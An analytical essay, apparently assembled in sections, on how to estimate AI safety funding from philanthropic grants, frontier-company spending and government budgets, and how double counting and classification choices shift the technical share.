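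Adding duplicates worth D to a correct total of N makes the total too high by a fraction D/N. By the omission formula, it also shifts the technical share by (u − S) · D / (N + D), where u is now the technical share of the duplicates and S is the technical share of the correct total.

Since u − S is between −1 and 1, the shift in percentage points is always smaller than the percentage by which the total is too high. But relative to its correct value, the smaller side's share can be off by a larger percentage than the total. Filing the transfer as governance raises the governance share from 31.8% to 37.5%, an 18% increase over its correct value and twice the percentage error in the total.

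Removing the duplicate can also leave a large error in the technical share. Suppose the regrantor spends all 20 units on governance, so the correct split is 60 technical and 50 governance, or 54.5% technical. An estimator who counts the 20 units at the donor and assumes the regrantor funds technical work gets 80 technical and 30 governance. The total of 110 is right, but the technical share is 72.7%, 18 points too high.

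### How two published counts removed duplicates

In his funding overview, McAleese left Open Philanthropy's grants to LTFF out of its data and kept the grants LTFF made. He included Lightspeed Grants, also funded mainly by Tallinn, in the total for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For academic research, he tried to count only work that Open Philanthropy and similar funders had not paid for.

These steps deal with the largest known transfer to LTFF. Open Philanthropy gave the fund $3.1 million in 2023, about 4% of the roughly $80 million that came from the three main funders that year. Counting the grant twice would have shifted the technical share by less than 4 percentage points. The share would not have changed at all if the estimator had followed Open Philanthropy's label and set the grant aside as capacity building.

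*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* also says that LTFF received significant donations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but doesn't mention removing them. It lists members of Giving What We Can, who pledge to donate at least 10% of their income, as a separate source of about $1 million a year. LTFF is one of the funds Giving What We Can suggests to its members, so some of that money may already be in LTFF's total.

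Subtracting a transfer also causes an error if the total never included the money. An estimate based only on Open Philanthropy's AI focus area would already exclude grants filed under capacity building, so subtracting a $3.1 million grant filed there would make the total too low.

A 2025 spreadsheet of effective altruism funding had the same problem on a larger scale. It covers all causes, and the main overlap is between Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, which recommends grants to global health charities and gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. A similar count from 2022 appears to have dropped every GiveWell grant that had Open Philanthropy among its donors. This removes too much if a grant has several donors. If Open Philanthropy paid $4 million of a $10 million grant, dropping the whole grant also removes $6 million from other donors. The 2025 spreadsheet instead uses a closer check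 of the grants and subtracts the overlap from Open Philanthropy's figures.

Removing money counted twice requires a list of grants. The compiler later added figures for Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy and others, and where these are only annual totals, nobody can match them with other funders' grants. One reader suggested starting from the recipients. Someone who had written earlier posts on historical funding was interested in doing this, but had found it much harder than expected to get the data from all the relevant charities.

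### Itemised grants and annual totals

The same money can also appear twice within one dataset. For example, the event dataset lists $176.8 million in itemised grants from Open Philanthropy and about $304.5 million in annual totals. The annual totals cover what Open Philanthropy gave each year, whether or not the compiler recorded the individual grants.

The two figures overlap, so adding them would count many grants twice. In March 2017, for example, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in general support, which made up most of that year's total of $43.2 million. Adding the itemised grant to the annual total would count that $30 million as $60 million. Adding the two figures for Open Philanthropy as a whole would give $481.3 million, 58% more than the larger figure.

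Subtracting the itemised grants from the annual totals is no safer, because the two figures may not cover the same work. The difference, about $128 million, may therefore not be the value of the grants missing from the itemised list. The compiler describes the annual totals as full budgets, yet the entry for 2024, about $28 million, covers only technical safety. LTFF's annual totals add up to $3.64 million, but its itemised grants add up to $6.41 million. A total can't be smaller than the grants within it, so the two LTFF figures must cover different years or different grants.

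In the overall funding charts, the compiler uses only annual totals for Open Philanthropy and LTFF, and only itemised grants for every other donor. This prevents a donor from being counted twice, but it doesn't remove money that one donor gave to another. Such transfers are hard to find because the dataset has no recipient column and mentions recipients only in the descriptions. The itemised grants are less complete than the annual totals but more useful for measuring the technical share, since about 89% of the money in them is classified by research direction.

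### Money that changes category

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as one of the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a technical group. CSET is a policy institute at Georgetown University, so an estimator would normally classify grants to it as governance. If CSET gives some of that money to FAR.AI for technical research, the money moves from the governance category to the technical one.

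CSET's *Foundational Research Grants* describes a programme that funds outside technical teams whose results can inform policy. Its grantees include the Center for AI Safety, for work on measuring and reducing deception by AI systems, and researchers at Stanford, for work on what access to a model auditors need.

The source of CSET's money for FAR.AI is unverified. Open Philanthropy is a plausible source because it committed $55 million over five years to founding CSET in 2019. But the description of CSET's programme doesn't identify its funder, and FAR.AI isn't among the nine grantees listed there. FAR.AI's announcement doesn't include the amount CSET gave. An estimator would need to ask CSET or FAR.AI for the amount and the original funder.

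The amount is probably small. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* page reproduces a database entry, dated September 2025, for $28,675,000 over three years from Open Philanthropy to FAR.AI. That is 96% of the announced $30 million. Adding the $6.65 million Good Ventures field-building grant would bring the sum to $35.3 million, so the announcement may have rounded down or left out some of this money. Either way, most of the "multi-funder" support seems to have come from one funder.

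For larger transfers, the change of category affects the split more than the double counting does. Suppose a donor gives 60 units to technical work and 40 to a policy institute, which passes 5 of the 40 to a technical group. The correct technical share is 65%. Adding the donor's and the institute's grants together counts the 5 units twice, giving 65 technical and 40 governance, or 61.9% technical. Deleting the institute's grant while leaving all 40 units under governance corrects the total but lowers the technical share to 60%, which is even further from the correct figure.

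FAR.AI also passes money on, through a grant programme that uses $12 million from Open Philanthropy, according to its *Grantmaking* page. One of the grants supports Nicholas Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley, who is studying how to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess or Go better than people. This money stays on the technical side, but it would be counted twice in a total that included both Open Philanthropy's grant and FAR.AI's. Checking only organisations with "fund" in their names would miss this double counting.

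### Programmes with several funders

Several funders can also pay into one programme, whose announced total includes all their contributions. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. An estimator can count this money by donor, as $15 million from the NSF and $5 million from Open Philanthropy, or by recipient, as $20 million in research grants. Counting by recipient requires leaving out Open Philanthropy's payment to the NSF. An estimator who adds the NSF's $20 million to a database that already includes that payment counts the $5 million twice and gets $25 million.

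Because the programme funds technical research, the extra $5 million raises the technical share. In a field with $60 million of technical and $40 million of governance funding, the share would rise from 60% to 61.9%. McAleese's overview includes the NSF's full $10 million for 2023 in its estimate of academic funding, which it lists separately from the main funds. Adding that to Open Philanthropy's total for the year would count Open Philanthropy's contribution to the programme twice if the total already includes it. That contribution would be $2.5 million a year if spread evenly.

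The event dataset includes notes on this overlap and on a similar one in the Alignment Project, a British government programme also funded by OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences. The dataset still lists the full $20 million for the NSF, so the notes help only if the estimator reads them before adding up the amounts.

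## Estimating spending inside frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies pay for most of their safety work out of investment and revenue, so this spending does not appear in grant databases. Researchers who want to estimate it have to combine the companies' disclosures with outsiders' headcounts and guesses about pay.

### What the companies disclose

Anthropic has published something close to a safety budget, measured in computing power rather than dollars. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed reporting how it divides its computing power among uses. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development (R&D) from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. For research done by AI itself, the figure was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones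 para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of safety work. The 6% leaves out salaries and policy work.

More figures came out in October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before listing its shares in the United States. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Its computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Neither total shows what share went to safety.

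OpenAI has promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, according to The Indian Express's *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. These reports are useful for judging safety, but they don't show how many people OpenAI employs on it or what they cost. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are parts of much larger businesses, and Alphabet and Meta publish R&D spending for the whole company, including products such as advertising software and headsets. Estimates for all three still have to rely on outsiders' headcounts.

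### Team size times cost

The usual substitute for a published budget is

cost = team size × median gross salary × overhead multiplier.

The multiplier covers payroll taxes, benefits, offices, travel and computing. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese applied this formula to Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Conjecture as they were in 2023. He reasoned that taxes and benefits typically add about 30% to a salary, and settled on a multiplier of about two after finding ratios of 1.6 and 3.3 at two non-profits. He estimated the four companies' combined spending at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Adding this to the roughly $80 million of grants from the three main funders that year would make company spending 29% of the total.

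McAleese didn't apply the multiplier evenly. For Anthropic, he used a cost per employee of $600,000 and a salary of $360,000, a ratio of 1.7. A ratio of two would add $3 million a year for a team of 25, the middle of his range for team size.

The next table updates the model with team sizes from McAleese's 2025 headcount. It keeps his 2023 salary figures, uses a multiplier of exactly two, replaces Conjecture with Meta, and assumes that Meta pays as much as OpenAI.

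| Company | Team, 2023 model | Team, 2025 count | Salary | Updated annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10–40 | 40 | $360,000 | $28.8 million |
| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | 30 | $200,000 | $12.0 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | 15 | $290,000 | $8.7 million |
| Meta | Not included | 5 | $290,000 (assumed) | $2.9 million |
| Total | | 90 | | $52.4 million |

The 2023 salary figures are probably too low by now. Much of the pay at these companies also comes in shares, which gross salary figures may leave out. But the size of Anthropic's team affects the estimate far more than pay does.

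| Single change to the update | Total |
|---|---|
| None | $52.4 million |
| Multiplier of 1.6 | $41.9 million |
| Multiplier of 3.3 | $86.5 million |
| Salaries 50% higher | $78.6 million |
| 40 people at Google DeepMind, as one reader suggested | $56.4 million |
| 440 people at Anthropic | $340.4 million |

The figure of 440 comes from assuming that Anthropic's safety team has grown as fast as the company. Anthropic had 300 employees in about 2023, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. A team of 25 was then 8.3% of the staff, and 8.3% of the present staff of 5,300 is about 440. McAleese's own model gave Anthropic only 164 employees, which would make the present team about 810. Neither figure is a good estimate, because the safety fraction may well have fallen as the company hired salespeople and customer support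 staff. But a team of 40 would be under 1% of Anthropic's staff, which seems low for a company that presents itself as focused on safety.

### Computing costs

McAleese thought his 2023 estimate was probably too low because companies such as OpenAI must spend much more on computing than non-profits like Redwood Research. Anthropic's disclosures now allow a rough check. If a fraction f of its computing bill goes to R&D, safety computing is 6% of that fraction, or 0.06 × f × the bill. The table applies three guesses for f to the $8.95 billion bill for the first half of 2026 and to the $7.3 billion that thezvi quotes for all of 2025.

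| R&D fraction of the bill | Safety computing, 2025 | Safety computing, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $110 million | $134 million |
| 50% | $219 million | $269 million |
| 75% | $329 million | $403 million |

Even the lowest figure for 2025 is more than three times McAleese's 2023 total for four companies. The calculation applies one week's share to whole periods that ended before that week began, so it shows the order of magnitude at best. The two bills also may not cover exactly the same expenses.

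The result also casts doubt on the headcount. Spending $219 million on computing for 40 people would be about $5.5 million each, compared with $0.5 million each for 440. Either Anthropic has many more safety researchers than the 2025 count lists, or each of them uses an extraordinary amount of computing. Both could be true, since AI agents now do a large part of the company's research. As this continues, estimates based on the number of employees will become less informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of AI R&D spending, which would help show how much of the cost a headcount misses.

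Proposals to slow AI development may lead to better data. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing they use for AI R&D, safety R&D and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. These reports would replace the guess for f with a measurement, but salaries and policy work would still need separate figures.

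### Safety work outside the safety team

Some safety work is part of the cost of running a company's products or internal systems. Anthropic sends every action of the roughly 30,000 AI agents on its main internal platform through an automated monitor, according to Mint. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, about 50 of which reach a human. Counting only the people who read those 50 would miss nearly all of the cost. The 6% may also miss it if Anthropic treats monitoring as an operating cost rather than research.

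The same problem arises with classifiers that block dangerous requests from customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a disclosure in which these classifiers use 4% of a company's computing and research unrelated to capabilities uses another 4%. Counting the classifiers as safety along with the research would double the total from 4% to 8%. The classifiers fit the definition of technical work used here because they make a deployed system safer, but they are also a cost of selling the product, like fraud checks at a bank.

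Safety decisions can also cost a company money without any spending. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The delay may have cost it a great deal in lost sales, but these aren't resources spent on technical or governance work, so they belong in neither T nor G.

### Research that also improves the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It began as a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017 and later made chatbots much more useful. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interviewee says that alignment and safety "go hand in hand with capabilities", and the interviewer cites this method as an example. An estimator could count such work as safety because of its purpose, or leave it out because a company with no interest in safety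 would pay for it anyway.

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic counted computing that served safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work, and called its figures conservative for that reason. The size of this mixed category is unknown. If it were 10% of R&D computing, assigning half of it to safety would raise Anthropic's safety share from 6% to 11%.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities. They want a definition that a government could use to limit AI progress, and such a limit would give companies an incentive to relabel their work as safety. They note that classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities would be simple and hard to cheat, but would leave companies no room to use their computing for safety. Counting only the doubtful cases as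 capabilities, along with the clear ones, suits a limit on capabilities research, but it would make an estimate of safety spending too low.

At the other extreme, Anthropic argues in its prospectus that making AI safer requires more powerful AI, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. Taken literally, this would make almost the whole company a safety project, with a computing bill far larger than any grant in the field. A workable test is to count only work the company would not fund if it cared only about sales. Deciding what passes will often be a guess, but the test at least excludes ordinary model training.

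### Pre-release tests and safety frameworks

A company's safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out which dangers the company will test for and how it will respond to them. Policy staff may write the framework, engineers run the tests it requires, and executives use the results to decide whether to release a model. If the tests lead engineers to retrain the model or add safeguards, the project also counts as technical when work is classified by risk pathway.

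Rules for sorting work into technical and governance already disagree about evaluations, and staff are harder to separate inside a company. McAleese's tables list 90 technical and 20 non-technical FTEs at the four companies, a technical share of 82%. If 10 of the 90 mainly test models before release, moving them to governance lowers the share to 73%. A count by method would keep them as technical, and would also count engineers who run tests only because a law requires it as technical.

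Payments to outside evaluators could be counted twice. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems. If it pays them, the money will appear in both its costs and the evaluators' budgets, so an estimate that counts money where it is received should leave the payment out of Anthropic's total.

Anthropic's in-house institute is hard to classify for a different reason. Anthropic lists the institute's research areas as the economic effects of AI, threats and resilience, AI systems in use, and AI-driven R&D. A study of how models behave in use could help engineers, while a study of AI's effect on jobs is meant for governments and might fall outside a narrow definition of AI safety.

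### Policy teams, lobbying and donations

McAleese's 2025 tables list 10 governance FTEs each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but include Anthropic and Meta only on the technical side. A reader asked why the tables included Google DeepMind but not other companies with safety or governance teams, and McAleese agreed to add more companies to the non-technical list. Anthropic clearly does policy work, as its *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out proposals for regulation. Adding 10 governance FTEs each for Anthropic and Meta would lower the technical share of the four companies' headcount from 82% to 69%, and the technical share of the whole headcount from 54.7% to 53.7%.

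The cost of these teams can be estimated in the same way as for technical staff. Forty people at an assumed salary of $250,000, with a multiplier of two, cost $20 million a year. The estimate for the technical teams is $52.4 million, so they account for 72% of the companies' combined spending on both groups.

Lobbying reports are a second source. In the United States, companies that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports with Congress giving their total lobbying spending and the subjects they lobbied on. The reports don't divide the total by subject, so Meta's spending on AI lobbying is mixed with its spending on privacy, competition and other subjects. A company's total includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, which file their own reports, so adding the two sets of reports counts that money twice. The total can also include the salaries of in-house lobbyists, which may already be in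 the estimate for the policy team.

Companies cannot legally give money directly to federal candidates, but they can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, which are political committees that spend independently of candidates. These donations are public, unlike donations to 501(c)(4) groups.

Grants to outside bodies are easier to find. In 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million of grants for technical safety research, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced a $10 million fund mainly for testing models. Counting this money at the recipient groups it with other grants instead of in-house spending, as with grants from the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with governments on the economic and social effects of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). McAleese's overview excludes effects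 on the labour market, so it would not count much of this commitment. Treating the whole commitment as one year's governance spending would lower the companies' technical share from 72% to 19%.

### Does company lobbying count as safety governance?

Critics doubt that AI companies' lobbying counts as safety governance. A teaser for a column by Hiltzik, in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), describes the regulation that large AI companies propose as tantamount to self-regulation. If that is right, lobbying for it protects the companies from stricter rules, and counting that lobbying as safety governance would credit them for opposing safety governance.

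The argument over Anthropic's leaked draft bill shows how hard it is to classify even one proposal. The bill would have set federal rules for AI developers and overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised it for blocking state rules while making it very hard for the federal government to stop a dangerous system. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi judged the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and was not convinced it was better than no bill.

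Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin with examples of decisions that had hurt the company in some way. He cited its support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety transparency, and for export limits on advanced chips. This is good evidence that some of Anthropic's policy work would count as safety governance if an independent group did it. It doesn't settle how to count the draft bill, and opinions of the company are changing. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic, now a listed company, is losing allies in the safety movement.

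Sorting lobbying by measure is fairer than counting all or none of it. Spending in support of SB 53 would count, but not spending on a bill that mainly removes duties from developers. However, lobbying reports don't show how much was spent on each measure, and informed people disagree about bills that add some duties and remove others. It is more practical to leave lobbying out of the main estimate and show the share again with it included.

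### Effect on the technical share

The missing-resources formula shows how much company spending could matter. Suppose a count of grants totals $554 million, Manifund's total for 2025, with 60% going to technical work, and leaves out in-house company spending. The low case adds only the staff costs estimated above. The high case also adds $219 million for Anthropic's safety computing, though up to $14 million of this may already be included in the staff multiplier. The last two rows also count an illustrative $100 million of company lobbying and political spending as governance.

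| Company spending added | Technical | Governance | Technical share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | 60.0% |
| Low | $52 million | $20 million | 61.4% |
| High | $271 million | $20 million | 71.4% |
| Low, with lobbying | $52 million | $120 million | 53.0% |
| High, with lobbying | $271 million | $120 million | 63.9% |

Excluding lobbying, counting company spending raises the technical share by 1 to 11 percentage points. The high estimate includes safety computing only at Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spent as much on it, the share would reach 81%. If lobbying is also counted, the share can fall instead, but only if spending on computing is small or left out.

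The technical share of staff is less affected, because McAleese's headcount already includes the companies' technical teams. But it would rise from 54.7% to 66.8% if Anthropic had 440 safety staff instead of 40.

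## Adding government spending

Governments support AI safety mostly by employing people, running research programmes and buying services, so little of their money appears in databases of philanthropic grants, and estimates have to draw on other sources. Departmental budgets show planned spending. Research councils, which fund university science, publish their awards, and procurement records list contracts with outside firms, for example to test a model. Public bodies' annual reports and accounts show actual spending, but they come out months after the financial year ends.

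### Announced, allocated and spent

These sources describe money at different stages. A minister announces a sum, a department allocates it in a budget, and a public body later spends some or all of it.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, could have spent up to £183.9 million in 2025–26. It spent £152.3 million, 17% less, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). ARIA does not try to reach its limit, because it expands or stops projects as results come in. In March 2026, it had £370.4 million left to pay under existing research agreements, but could end any of them with 60 days' notice. Its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has £21.7 billion of long-term contracts that it cannot cancel, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025). So two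 public commitments of the same size can differ greatly in how likely they are to be spent.

Allocations can also change during the year. In its budget memorandum for 2026–27, DSIT warns that it may move money between activities if some underspend. Reorganisations make the money harder to follow. Computer Weekly reports that the government is setting up a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and that a member of the House of Lords asked for reassurance about the AI Security Institute during the transition. If the institute changes departments, its budget will move to another set of accounts.

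### Five public bodies

The table gives recent figures for five bodies. The figures for the American, European and Canadian bodies come from the event dataset and McAleese's 2025 headcount, not from official accounts.

| Body | Money | Status | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million over four years | Allocated | Over 100 technical |
| | £120 million more, no period given | Announced | |
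| ARIA, "Mathematics for Safe AI" | £14.6 million in 2025–26 | Spent | Not separate |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million in 2024 | Unclear | 10 (McAleese's estimate) |
| EU AI Office | €9.08 million | Unclear | 50 (McAleese's estimate) |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Announced | Not in McAleese's tables |

The British institute's £240 million comes from the government's 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. It is part of £2 billion for AI that covers 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine, so the institute's average is £60 million a year. The further £120 million comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published days before the October 2026 Budget. It would raise the institute's budget by half if spread over the same four years, or triple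 one year's budget if spent in a single year.

The institute's spending is harder to isolate than ARIA's because the institute is part of DSIT. DSIT (2026) reports that the institute has grown to over 100 technical staff. McAleese's headcount includes 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs at the institute. Replacing the 50 with 100 raises the technical share of the whole headcount from 54.7% to 56.7%. If the institute's non-technical staff have also doubled, the share is 55.5%.

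The event dataset records Safeguarded AI, ARIA's programme on AI safety, at $74 million, converted from an announced £59 million. ARIA's accounts break spending down by research area, not by programme, and Safeguarded AI presumably belongs to the area called "Mathematics for Safe AI". That area cost £2.3 million in 2024–25 and £14.6 million in 2025–26, together 29% of the announced sum. During the second year, ARIA changed parts of the programme to concentrate on technical foundations and tools. Its 60-day notice period means it may not spend the rest.

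The American centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It now shares the initials CAISI with the Canadian institute, so anyone searching for those letters can confuse their budgets. Canada's C$50 million over five years is C$10 million a year, or about $7.3 million at the dataset's exchange rate. The dataset lists the full $36.5 million as one itemised grant.

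### The same body on different sides

The event dataset lists the EU AI Office's €9.08 million ($9.8 million) under evaluations. McAleese counted the office's 50 staff as governance, and they are the largest row in his non-technical table. An estimator who takes money from the dataset and staff from McAleese's headcount will therefore probably count the office's money as technical and its staff as governance.

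Both classifications may be reasonable. The $9.8 million is technical by method if it pays for model tests, and staff who write and enforce rules do governance work. But if the money and the staff support the same activity, one classification should change. Moving all 50 staff to the technical side would raise the technical share of McAleese's headcount from 54.7% to 59.2%. Suppose again that 60% of the dataset's $353.9 million outside field-building is technical, including evaluations. Moving the office's $9.8 million to governance would lower that share from 60% to 57.2%.

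More importantly, the compiler filed whole national institutes under evaluations. The Canadian, Australian, American and EU entries total $76.0 million, or 79% of the evaluations money in the dataset. Treating all four as governance bodies would lower the technical share from 60% to 38.5%. Some staff at these institutes surely negotiate, write standards or advise ministers, so the true technical share probably lies between the two figures.

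Britain's original taskforce is harder to classify. The government announced £100 million for it in April 2023, and it later became the AI Security Institute. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* describes its planned work as communication about AI risk, international coordination and regulation, all of which are governance. Today the institute mainly studies and tests advanced models. The compiler filed the taskforce under field-building instead of technical or governance work, and its $125 million makes up 38% of the field-building total.

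The next table shows how the choice affects the technical share, with the same 60% assumption and all other field-building left out.

| Treatment of the taskforce's $125 million | Technical share |
|---|---|
| Field-building, left out | 60.0% |
| All technical | 70.4% |
| All governance | 44.3% |
| Two thirds technical, like McAleese's staff estimate | 61.7% |

Classifying all the institute's money as technical rather than governance changes the share by 26 points, more than any other entry discussed so far. Dividing the money in proportion to technical and governance staff gives almost the same share as leaving it out, but only because the institute's estimated staff mix happens to be close to the mix assumed for everything else.

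### What counts as public spending on AI safety

Most philanthropic funders in these databases chose their grants with AI safety in mind, but governments often pay for work that overlaps with AI safety and has another main purpose. An estimator has to decide how much of that work to include.

Enforcing AI law is one example. The EU's AI Act covers both the most capable general-purpose models and ordinary products such as software that screens job applicants. Checking a frontier company's risk assessment is AI safety governance by any definition, but investigating a biased hiring tool counts only under a definition broader than McAleese's, which leaves out bias. If half of the AI Office's 50 staff worked on matters outside the narrower definition, removing them would raise the technical share of the headcount to 56.0%. Member states' regulators also enforce the act, so a broad count that included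 them could add far more governance staff than the AI Office has.

"Trustworthy AI" research raises the same problem on the technical side. In 2022 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees Britain's research councils, announced £117 million for centres that train doctoral students in AI. Its priorities included responsible and trustworthy AI, health, agriculture, defence and the creative industries. An estimator could count the whole £117 million, none of it, or only the part that pays for students working on safety, which would require a list of their projects. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that academic funding outside the main philanthropic funds was worth between $220,000 and $64 million to AI safety. The range comes from the choice of definition, since the low figure counts only academics connected with effective altruism and the high one includes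 others.

Military assurance programmes test whether AI systems will work reliably for the armed forces. The event dataset includes $10 million for GARD, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA on defending machine-learning systems against deliberate deception. This is robustness research, so it fits the definition of technical work used here. The argument against counting it is that it aims to make military systems dependable, which may not reduce the risks that AI safety funders worry about. Leaving GARD out lowers the technical share of the dataset's money from 60% to 58.8%. Including every defence programme that tests software with some AI in it would change the share much more.

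### A narrow and a broad count for Britain

Britain publishes enough figures to show how the total depends on what is counted. The narrow count for the four financial years from 2026–27 includes the AI Security Institute's £240 million, the extra £120 million and the £42 million that remains of Safeguarded AI's announced £59 million. The total is £402 million, assuming the extra £120 million falls within those four years.

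A broader count adds other security measures from the 2026 Budget. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, puts "AI security initiatives" at more than £415 million. The total includes the institute's £120 million, £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in computer systems. Much of this pays for using AI against biological and cyber threats, not for making AI safer. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. techUK's list omits this unit, though it is closer to the usual meaning of AI safety than most of what the list includes.

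The broadest count adds the £1.6 billion that UKRI has committed to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. This money is for AI in general, not specifically for safety. UKRI's existing AI work includes a system that detects railway faults. Some of the £1.6 billion pays for work that UKRI does on DSIT's behalf, so it could overlap with the other sums.

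To calculate a technical share, two thirds of the institute's money counts as technical in the next table. The agentic unit counts as governance and everything else as technical by method. The last column converts the annual average to dollars at $1.25 to the pound and adds it to a count of $554 million, 60% of which is technical. This assumes the count contains no British government money.

| Definition | Four-year total | Technical share of British money | Technical share after adding it |
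|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | £402 million | 70% | 62% |
| Broad | £737 million | 78% | 65% |
| Broadest | £2,337 million | 93% | 79% |

The narrow count of government spending barely changes the field's technical share. The broadest count raises it by 19 percentage points, although most of the added money has little to do with reducing risks from AI. Anyone who includes general AI research on the technical side should at least look for equally broad public spending on governance, such as the cost of regulators that deal with AI. Otherwise the technical share rises only because AI safety is defined more broadly on that side.

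The narrow definition is fairer for comparing government spending with philanthropic grants. A broad count may still be useful for studying how a government manages all the effects of AI, and could include items such as the £23 million over three years for Britain's AI Economics Institute.

### Whether governments have overtaken philanthropy

The compiler of the event dataset concluded that government money overtook philanthropic money around 2023. The evidence supports this for money announced that year. The British taskforce and the US National Science Foundation's safety programme came to $145 million, or $140 million without Open Philanthropy's contribution to the American programme. The three main philanthropic funders gave about $80 million.

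The comparison favours governments because it counts several years of their money at once and uses a figure for philanthropy that leaves out much of the field-building. Coefficient Giving's figure for 2024 more than triples when security and field-building are included. If its giving in 2023 was similarly broad, philanthropy may have been ahead of governments even then.

Later figures contradict the claim more clearly. The dataset contains $339 million of government money, almost all of it from 2023 to 2025 and much of it meant to last for years. Coefficient Giving alone reports $519 million across 2024 and 2025. Even over the dataset's whole period, its itemised philanthropic grants total $415 million, more than the government money.

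Annual spending gives a similar result. The compiler puts the British institute's budget at about £50 million a year. Adding ARIA's £14.6 million, one year's share of the Canadian and Australian programmes, and the full American and EU entries brings government spending for 2025 to about $113 million. Coefficient Giving's total for that year was $351 million, and its $157 million for technical safety alone also exceeded the government figure. The government figure is rough and omits countries outside the dataset, but it would have to be about three times as large to match Coefficient Giving's total.

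Whether governments or philanthropy spend more on AI safety depends on what counts as AI safety. By the narrow definition, governments became a major source of money around 2023 but had not overtaken philanthropy by 2025. By a broad definition, governments spend more. The broadest British count averages £584 million a year, or about $730 million, twice what Coefficient Giving reported for 2025.

### Grants from public bodies

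Some public money reaches outside researchers as grants. The AI Security Institute set up a £5 million Challenge Fund that awards up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Anyone who counts money by recipient should subtract these grants from the institute's budget, as with any other regrantor.

### Computing time and other help in kind

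Public bodies also give researchers computing time, data and access to equipment. These can be worth as much as a grant but rarely have a published price. DSIT reports that Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol, launched in July 2025, and the government promised in its 2025 spending review to expand Britain's public computing capacity for AI research twentyfold. A safety group with time on such a machine can run experiments whose computing costs never appear in its budget.

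One way to value the computing time is by the cost of the machine. Pinsent Masons reports a pledge of up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh University. If the machine cost the full amount and lasted six years, it would cost £125 million a year before electricity and staff. Safety researchers using 1% of it would receive £1.25 million of computing a year. The alternative is to use the price a commercial provider would charge for the same time. If a project used 200,000 chip-hours, its computing would be worth £400,000 at £2 an hour or £800,000 at £4 an hour. The usage and prices are invented, but this second method requires only a record of hours and a current price list.

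The first method measures what the public paid, and the second measures what the researchers would otherwise have needed to raise. The second is usually more useful for counting resources going into AI safety, as long as the researchers would have bought the time. They might not have bought all of it, because people use more of something when it is free.

Companies give governments help in kind as well. HM Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of public money, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Counting the full £200 million would triple the lab's budget. But a credit is worth its full price only to someone who would have paid that price, and providing it may cost the company much less. An estimate could also count the credits twice, as company spending and as part of the lab's resources. The AI Security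 Institute's tests depend on agreements with frontier companies for access to their models, and this access has no obvious price.

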